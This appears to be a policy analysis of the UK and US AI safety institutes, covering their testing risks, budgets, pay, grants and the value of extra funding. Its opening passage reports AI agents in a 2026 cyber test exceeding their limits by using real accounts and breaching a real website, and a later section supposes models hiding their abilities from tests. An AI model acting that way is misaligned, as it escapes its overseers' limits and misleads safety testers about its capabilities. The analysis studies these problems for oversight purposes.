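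According to OpenAI (2026), AI agents in a July 2026 AISI test went beyond its limits 19 times, using real accounts and services outside the simulated network they had been told to attack. Two of the incidents involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. AISI had given the agents live internet access so they could download tools. It had named some systems as off limits but had not told the agents exactly how they could use the internet.

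The test began on 25 July. Security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour. There is no evidence that the files exposed by the OpenAI model reached anyone. But AISI is meant to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, and its agents misbehaved on the public internet for up to three days.

Private testers have the same problem. Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident, in which a model broke into a real website, the day after AISI discovered its own. AISI kept internet access off during the later Zero Energy test, which is safer but less realistic because real attackers can look things up and download tools. As models improve, an institute will have to spend more on containing them or accept less informative tests.

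### False assurance

Ministers and customers may treat a clean test result as proof of safety. AISI's founders tried to prevent this by refusing to certify models, but they can't control how others describe its work. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5, it cited CAISI's favourable view of its safeguards. A customer could reasonably have taken that as a government endorsement.

The danger grows as tests get worse at finding problems. In the worked example, passing the test cuts the chance that a model is dangerous from 1% to 0.3%. If models learned to hide their abilities and detection fell from 70% to 20%, passing would cut that chance only to 0.8%, but the certificate would look the same.

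A test result can also go out of date. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, relatively cheap training after the main run can change what a model can do. A government that tests an early version may therefore know little about the version customers eventually use.

So far, AISI has rarely reported reassuring findings. It has broken the safeguards of every system it tested, its directors warned the prime minister in a letter, and it publishes long lists of its tests' limitations. False assurance is a bigger risk where an institute's results reach the public only through the company whose system it tested.

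### Would companies test less?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will deal with the consequences, as when an insured driver stops locking the car. A developer that expects free government testing might do less testing itself.

Even a small cut in developers' own safety efforts could cancel the institute's benefit. In the worked example, others catch 80% of dangers without the institute, leaving 20%. The institute's work removes about 10.5% of the harm from those that remain. If developers relaxed and the share that others caught fell to 77%, the remaining harm would be 23% × 0.895 = 20.6% of the total, slightly more than the 20% with no institute.

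There is little sign yet that developers do less safety work of their own because the institutes test their models. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards in the month before launch, while it was also cooperating with government testers. OpenAI gave its own model the highest risk rating before AISI published its findings. Neither account comes from a neutral observer, and both companies have their own strong reasons to avoid a scandal. The institutes' limited powers may help prevent this, because a developer can't hand responsibility for its model to AISI if it knows AISI won't certify it.

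### Dependence on access

An institute that needs a company's permission to test its models has a reason not to upset the company. AISI needs more than ordinary access, because it also asks developers to turn off safeguards so it can see what a model can do. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI says it does not aim to compare specific models or developers, and it leaves the models in its safeguard comparisons unnamed. This may be necessary to keep developers' co-operation, but it means that customers can't use the report to avoid the models with the weakest safeguards.

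AISI named OpenAI's models in December despite the alarming result. OpenAI has publicly thanked AISI for its handling of the July incident, so publishing bad news has not obviously damaged their relationship. But AISI has not yet tested other companies' leading models on Zero Energy, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI's are unusually dangerous or were just tested first.

The American arrangements have the opposite weakness. After the June withdrawal, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. A company that has seen the Commerce Department withdraw a rival's product is unlikely to refuse a "voluntary" test. This should make CAISI's access more dependable, but companies could become wary of reporting their own problems if they think officials will respond with a ban. Conner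 notes that the framework is unpublished, so outsiders don't know whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the framework could reduce AISI's access while improving CAISI's.

### Changes of mandate

Both institutes got new names and priorities in 2025, after elections changed their governments. The British government said AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Trump administration presented CAISI as a partner for industry that would also guard against foreign restrictions on American companies. New governments can therefore change an institute's purpose every few years, while the dangers it is meant to prepare for may take a decade to appear.

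The British institute's work changed less than its new name suggests. Ten months after the renaming, AISI's published trends still covered loss of control, persuasion and emotional dependence on chatbots, as well as crime and national security. CAISI also survived, and its staff and agreements with companies were in place when the administration decided in 2026 that it needed to know what new models could do. This is some evidence that a government should keep its expertise through periods when it sees little use for it.

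American access could still change quickly because it depends heavily on the president. Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses the ordinary rulemaking process. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government that starts by asking whether a model can help build cyber weapons could end up asking why the model's answers disagree with federal policy. For that reason, it prefers CAISI's voluntary tests. An elected government is entitled to change an institute's priorities, but if companies and voters come to see the tests as political, they will have less reason to believe the institute's warnings.

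## What would additional funding buy?

Extra funding would mostly buy specialists, computing and outside research. The $17 million increase proposed for CAISI would pay for about 48 specialists at an assumed full cost of $350,000 each, with nothing left for computing. AISI's extra £120 million could pay for 100 more specialists for three years, £36 million of computing and just over 50 research grants.

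More money alone wouldn't give an institute access to a model that a company withholds, or the power to stop a release. Those limits probably matter more for AISI, which already has just over a hundred technical staff, than for CAISI, which has only about $10 million a year.

### Where the money goes

The American budget request for fiscal 2027 gives the most detailed breakdown of additional funding. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the proposed increase for CAISI at $17.0 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* itemises $16.1 million of that, and the rest appears to be an inflation adjustment for the agency's existing AI work.

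| Cost | Amount | Share of the itemised increase |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | $5.1 million | 32% |
| Research and development contracts | $3.0 million | 18% |
| Other contracted services | $2.7 million | 17% |
| Equipment, maintenance and supplies | $2.4 million | 15% |
| Communications and utilities | $1.9 million | 12% |
| Grants | $0.8 million | 5% |
| Travel, transport and printing | $0.1 million | 1% |

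NIST plans to create 34 posts but expects to fill them gradually, so it budgets for the equivalent of 25 people working all year. Once all 34 posts are filled, pay and benefits would rise from $5.1 million to about $6.8 million. If the funding increase stayed the same size, $1.7 million less would be left for everything else.

The request has no separate line for computing, secure facilities or test environments. CAISI would probably pay for them from the lines for contracts, utilities and equipment, which together make up just over 60% of the increase.

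DSIT's budget tables list a single figure for AISI, £66 million for 2025/26, so outsiders have to estimate how it is divided between staff and other costs. A mid-level specialist there earns about £110,000, and the employer's pension contribution and national insurance add roughly £34,000. A hundred technical staff at that rate would cost about £14 million a year, or about a fifth of the budget. The rest has to cover policy and support staff, premises, computing, contractors, test environments and grants.

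Test environments are expensive mainly because specialists have to build them. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, may have cost about £2.9 million on the earlier estimate. Building two like it each year would cost about £6 million, a tenth of the annual budget planned before October. The cost of secure facilities is harder to estimate. Testers need these facilities so they can handle secret information about weapons and keep AI agents away from real systems, which some agents reached during AISI's July test.

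### Why testing may need more computing

Testers usually limit how much computing an AI agent can use, which makes tests cheaper. When researchers at the AI Security Institute raised those limits on tests of hacking, software, mathematics and other subjects, they found that tests with the usual limits can systematically underestimate what agents can do. In the institute's cyber tests, newer models also gained more from the extra computing than older ones did.

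According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, extra computing helps most when agents can check their own work, for instance by running code or trying out an attack. On a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within the standard computing limit. An institute short of money could therefore spend less on medical tests and more on hacking tests.

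Even for hacking, testing costs rise steeply with the computing used per attempt. AISI plotted its results on a scale where each step multiplies the computing by ten. Suppose an institute tests ten models a year, giving each model ten attempts at each of 20 hacking tasks. At $168 per attempt, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy, the 2,000 attempts would cost $336,000, or about £250,000. Ten times as much computing per attempt would raise the bill to about £2.5 million, and a hundred times as much would raise it to about £25 million. AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

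Priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion partly protects the AI Security Institute (AISI) from these costs. But the programme's machines are mostly useful for research and for models that anyone can download. Closed models run on the companies' own servers, so AISI needs either free access or money to pay for it.

### Pay and hiring

Pay at both institutes is well below what AI companies offer. The British figures come from the AI Security Institute's September 2026 job advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*, and the American figures come from the salaries NIST lists for CAISI's 34 new posts.

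| Post | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| AISI, lowest advertised level | £65,000–£75,000 ($87,000–$101,000) |
| AISI, middle level | £105,000–£115,000 ($141,000–$154,000) |
| AISI, highest level | £145,000 ($194,000) |
| CAISI, 21 of the new posts | $143,913 |
| CAISI, 10 of the new posts | $169,279 |
| CAISI, three support posts | $77,771 |

NIST had 93 posts for all its AI work in fiscal 2026. If CAISI's share of those posts matched its share of the money, it had about 18 of them, and the request would nearly triple its staff. This is a rough guess, because CAISI may spend a larger or smaller share of its budget on staff than the rest of NIST's AI programme does.

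The Star contrasted AISI's £145,000 pay ceiling with company pay packages worth millions of dollars. A $2 million package is about ten times that ceiling. Paying 100 specialists $2 million each would cost $200 million a year, above AISI's average budget of $121 million.

AISI already pays more than ordinary civil service rates. At its highest level, almost half of the £145,000 package is a technical allowance on top of a base salary of £74,605. The allowance doesn't count towards the pension, so the employer's 28.97% contribution applies only to the base salary.

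The pay ceiling for junior staff doesn't seem to have kept up with the market. A 2025 AISI advertisement copied by Jobijoba, a job-listings site, offered £65,000 to £75,000 at the lowest level, the same as in September 2026. The base salary rose by 12% between the two advertisements and the allowance fell by the same amount in pounds, so recruits got a better pension but no more pay.

AISI has still hired people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It offers early access to frontier models, freedom from commercial pressure and direct contact with ministers, which a typical company job does not. Some people will give up a lot of money for these, but nobody knows how many more would.

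### Two worked examples

CAISI's $17 million would pay for 48 specialists at an assumed $350,000 each. This is about $200,000 for pay and benefits, based on NIST's figures for full-time employees, plus $150,000 for equipment, premises, managers and support staff.

Those 48 people would have no extra money for computing, contractors or test environments. If CAISI set aside 30% of the increase ($5.1 million) for these, the remaining $11.9 million would pay for 34 specialists. NIST also plans 34 posts, though it expects each to cost less and would spend more on contracts and equipment.

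Estimating what AISI's £120 million would buy requires two more assumptions, because the HM Treasury announcement doesn't specify how the money will be divided or over what period. If it arrives in equal parts over three years, AISI gets £40 million a year. A specialist might cost £200,000 in total, with £144,000 for pay, pension and national insurance and an allowance of £56,000 for overheads. The grants in the table are £450,000 each, the average for AISI's main grant programme.

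| Share for staff, computing and grants | Extra specialists | Computing per year | New grants per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 200 | None | None |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 100 | £12 million | 17 |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 50 | £10 million | 44 |

In the middle row, AISI would double its technical staff and could run the hypothetical hacking programme nearly five times a year with ten times the usual computing power. Grants would total 53 over three years.

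This assumes that all the money pays for new work. If specialist pay rose by 10% a year, AISI could need up to £38.5 million of the £120 million to maintain what its original £60 million a year bought. The remaining £81.5 million, divided in the same way, would pay for about 68 new specialists, £24 million of computing and 36 grants over the three years. The new specialists' pay would rise too, so 68 is probably slightly high.

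### Paying outside researchers

Grants let an institute support research without hiring the researchers. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has run three schemes: Systemic Safety Grants, the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project. They enabled more than £34 million of funding in 2025, according to AISI's *Grants Manager* advertisement, although some of that came from partners.

The Alignment Project is by far the largest. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page gives the latest total as "over £27 million" for more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers can also get computing resources and advice from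 the institute's alignment team.

There was plenty of demand. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, including these three:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
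- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the economics of incentives and information to controlling AI, including the question of what a system should remember or forget.
- The physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce.

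AISI announced these grants in February 2026, so it is too early to judge whether the research has worked. Even good results would reduce risk only if developers used them.

The application figures give some idea of what more grant funding would buy. Funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals, at an average of £450,000 each, would have cost about £18 million. Those proposals had passed a first check for relevance and feasibility, but reviewers preferred the 60 they chose. Beyond those 41, AISI would be funding proposals that had failed the first check.

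How much a grant adds also depends on what other funders would support. Transformer calculated in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had funded only about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. AISI's £15 million ($20 million) was therefore a large addition in 2025. Coefficient Giving now expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, so a good proposal is more likely to find money elsewhere. If OpenAI, one of AISI's partners, would have spent its £5.6 million on similar research anyway, AISI mostly changed who chose the projects. That may still be worth something, because people might trust AISI's choice more than OpenAI's.

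The Challenge Fund is smaller and covers more subjects, from preventing misuse to protecting critical systems. It has £5 million and awards up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, so it has enough for at least 25 projects. Raywood reported that it prioritises ideas that would not go ahead without its support. This is the right test, but applicants have a strong incentive to claim they pass it.

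### Where money stops helping

An institute needs time to hire 100 specialists after its budget rises. Applicants to AISI can face six stages, from an initial assessment to an interview with senior leaders. If AISI filled posts as gradually as NIST expects to, 100 new posts would provide about 75 person-years of work in the first year.

Security checks further limit whom AISI can hire. It may hire people of any nationality, but everyone needs a criminal record check and basic security clearance before starting. AISI also strongly prefers people eligible for a counter-terrorism check, and some jobs need higher clearance. The 2025 advertisement on Jobijoba described clearance that required at least two years' residence in Britain. A well-qualified researcher arriving from California could therefore be unable to do the most sensitive work for some time.

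The government could use some of the money to raise pay instead of hiring more people. Doubling the pay of 20 specialists at the £145,000 ceiling would cost about £3 million a year before pension and tax, less than a tenth of the extra £40 million. This might improve the quality of tests more than hiring 15 additional staff, but ministers would have to accept public servants earning far more than ministers do.

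Access to models matters at least as much as staff. DSIT reported in 2026 that AISI had access agreements with the major developers, but AISI still didn't get access to Mythos 5.1 that autumn. Even when AISI can test a model, companies don't tell it how they trained the model, according to The Star. Extra testers can't make up for these gaps, although they could get more out of the access AISI has.

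AISI also cannot stop a developer from releasing a model. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give it binding regulatory functions. The minister replied that AISI was committed to "rigorous, scientific research", as Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records. In a Lords debate in June 2026, covered in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a speaker called for a legal power to delay launches, after AISI had tested a model whose release it could not prevent. The minister said AISI had early access because developers respected it. If so, legal powers might reduce developers' goodwill somewhat. Narayan has since promised to legislate "wherever necessary", without saying what a law would contain.

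The worked example of a £60 million institute illustrates how much these limits matter. Suppose a dangerous release would do £1 trillion of harm and the institute receives another £30 million a year. If it spends the money only on better tests, it must raise its detection rate from 70% to 80% to cover the cost. It would gain slightly more if developers or ministers acted on 35 warnings in 100 instead of 30. Losing access to a quarter of dangerous models would reduce the harm it prevents by £52 million a year, more than the better tests would gain.

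If the harm were £100 billion, better tests could not repay the £30 million, because even perfect detection would prevent only another £9 million of harm a year.

### Do returns fall faster for a larger institute?

An extra million dollars would probably do more for CAISI than for AISI. With a budget of $10 million, CAISI has to leave some dangers untested, and extra staff could start testing the most serious of them. AISI already tests for misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control, so more of its new money would go to testing the same dangers in greater depth, where each further gain from added computing takes ten times as much spending as the last.

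Suppose an institute's benefit rises with the logarithm of its budget, so that every doubling adds the same amount. Raising CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million would then add ln(28 ÷ 11) = 0.93 units of benefit for $17 million. Raising AISI's from £60 million to £90 million would add ln(90 ÷ 60) = 0.41 units for £30 million ($40 million). On this assumption, each extra dollar would add more than five times as much benefit at CAISI as at AISI.

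Nobody has shown that an institute's benefit follows this curve. NIST's forecast suggests that returns at CAISI would hardly fall, at least when measured by the number of reports on frontier models it publishes.

| Fiscal year | Reports without the increase | Reports with it | Cost of each extra report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4 | 8 | $4.0 million |
| 2028 | 4 | 10 | $2.7 million |
| 2029 to 2031, each year | 5 | 12 | $2.3 million |

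The existing $11 million works out at $2.2 million to $2.8 million a report, so the additional reports would cost about the same once the new staff had settled in. This is an agency's forecast in support of its own request. A count of reports also doesn't measure whether anyone acts on them, and it leaves out the work that CAISI never publishes.

Returns to additional funding could rise at first, because testing for biological or chemical threats may need several kinds of expert and a secure workplace before it produces anything useful. An institute that can afford only half of what it needs would get much less than half of the benefit. AISI has already paid these start-up costs, so it might put new money to use faster than CAISI.

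The two institutes can also learn from each other. AISI gives away much of its testing software, so CAISI can start from tools that British taxpayers have paid for. Repeating AISI's tests would add little new knowledge. CAISI may do best to spend extra money on work that only an American body can do, such as tests using American secrets.

### What else could the next pound buy?

The table compares what £1 million would buy from AISI and from the main alternatives.

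| Use | What £1 million buys | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| AISI specialists | Five people for a year | Whether they can get access to the models and act on what they find |
| Alignment Project grants | Two of average size | Whether developers will use the results |
| Challenge Fund grants | Five of the maximum size | Whether the work would have happened anyway |
| METR, an independent evaluator | Two months of its 2025 budget | Whether donors would have paid |
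| A regulator with the UK nuclear regulator's cost per employee | Six people for a year | Whether Parliament gives it useful powers |

Independent evaluators can usually hire faster and don't have to follow civil service pay scales. A government grant to METR would have made a large difference a few years ago, but METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. Additional public money would probably do more if it went to an evaluator that donors overlook, or to a contract for a particular test that a government needs.

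Academic grants take longer to produce results. A mathematician's work on alignment won't help a minister judge whether next month's model is dangerous, but it might eventually make every later model safer. Grant-funded research also depends less on access to frontier models, as long as researchers can answer their questions with open ones. Grants are therefore a good use of money that an institute can't quickly spend on hiring.

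The strongest alternative use of the money is a regulator with the power to delay a release. In the £1 trillion case, raising the chance that somebody acts on a warning from 30% to 80% adds £325 million a year to the institute's value, well above the £110 million a year that an enforcement body the size of the Office for Nuclear Regulation would cost. In the £100 billion case, the same increase adds only about £10 million a year, because the regulator would also act on more false alarms.

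Those estimates of the gains may be too high for Britain acting alone, because a British regulator could keep a model off the British market but criminals elsewhere could still use it to attack British hospitals. A regulator would also need somebody to find the dangers. A witness told the UK Parliament that AISI complements existing regulators because it understands the models in more depth. A country with no expertise should therefore probably pay for testers before enforcers, while Britain, which already has just over a hundred technical staff, may now gain more from enforcement.

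### Should the money come early or steadily?

If AI is likely to become much more dangerous within a few years, money spent now could be worth more than the same amount spent later. Gan modelled this for an AI company deciding how to divide its computing power. The company starts by using 50% for making its models more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Over 18 months, its AI advances from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts, and the danger of losing control of it grows.

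In the model, safety research produces knowledge that lowers every later risk. Knowledge gained by the end of month 2 gives 16 months of protection, compared with only one month if it is gained by the end of month 17. Doing more of the safety work early is therefore best. The AI models are also less useful then, so customers lose less by giving up computing.

In Gan's model, a regulator can move computing power from customers to safety research, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months. When the extra safety work is concentrated early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower.

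The extra safety work roughly halves the total risk accumulated over the period in both cases, so the two results are more similar than they look. If H is that total risk, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). H falls from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second.

Neither result is a forecast, because Gan assumed the starting risks of 75% and 25%, based on "risk judgments" in a scenario. The model also concerns a company's computing, which the company can move to safety research almost at once. A government has to recruit people first, and AISI's annual budget is only about 1% of what Anthropic spends on research computing. The model is therefore not evidence that an early increase for AISI would have a similar effect. Even for a company, the case for spending early weakens if safety research quickly becomes more productive, for instance because better AI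 tools do more of the work.

The value of learning early might carry over to an institute, but that depends on how long the knowledge stays useful. Suppose AISI has £120 million to spend over four years, and each £30 million lowers the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.01 percentage points for as long as the knowledge lasts. The table shows the total reduction over the four years under two spending plans.

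| How fast knowledge goes out of date | £30 million a year for four years | £60 million a year for two years, then nothing |
|---|---|---|
| It never does | 0.100 points | 0.140 points |
| Half of it is lost each year | 0.061 points | 0.073 points |
| All of it is lost after a year | 0.040 points | 0.040 points |

Early spending does 40% better than steady spending if the knowledge lasts, but the two do equally well if each new generation of models makes the old tests useless. If half the knowledge is lost each year and the real danger comes only in the fourth year, steady spending leaves AISI with two and a half times as much useful knowledge by then, because the institute is still learning.

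Institutes also benefit from steady funding because specialists are less likely to leave a company for a job that might disappear in two years, and staff who leave take much of their knowledge with them. Plans can also change easily. In February 2026, AISI expected to open a second round of applications to the Alignment Project that summer, but it later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. A researcher who had put together a team for the second round would have had to look for funding elsewhere.

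Gan's model also offers some support for promising money in advance. Committing to a constant share for safety before knowing how well the research will work does little harm in most of the cases he tested. The main exception is when safety research also makes models more capable, because the choice of share then matters more.

The plan before October was to give AISI a flat £60 million a year, which would have bought less each year as pay rose, just as models were becoming more capable. AISI could also have lost money by hiring too slowly, because DSIT could take funds from programmes that underspent. Such rules give an institute whose budget suddenly grows a reason to spend the increase quickly, even when waiting for better candidates would be wiser.

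One compromise is to keep staff funding steady, with increases to match pay, and to spend earlier on things that last, such as secure facilities and testing software. Simulated networks are a riskier early purchase, because new models may beat them as quickly as models beat Zero Energy.
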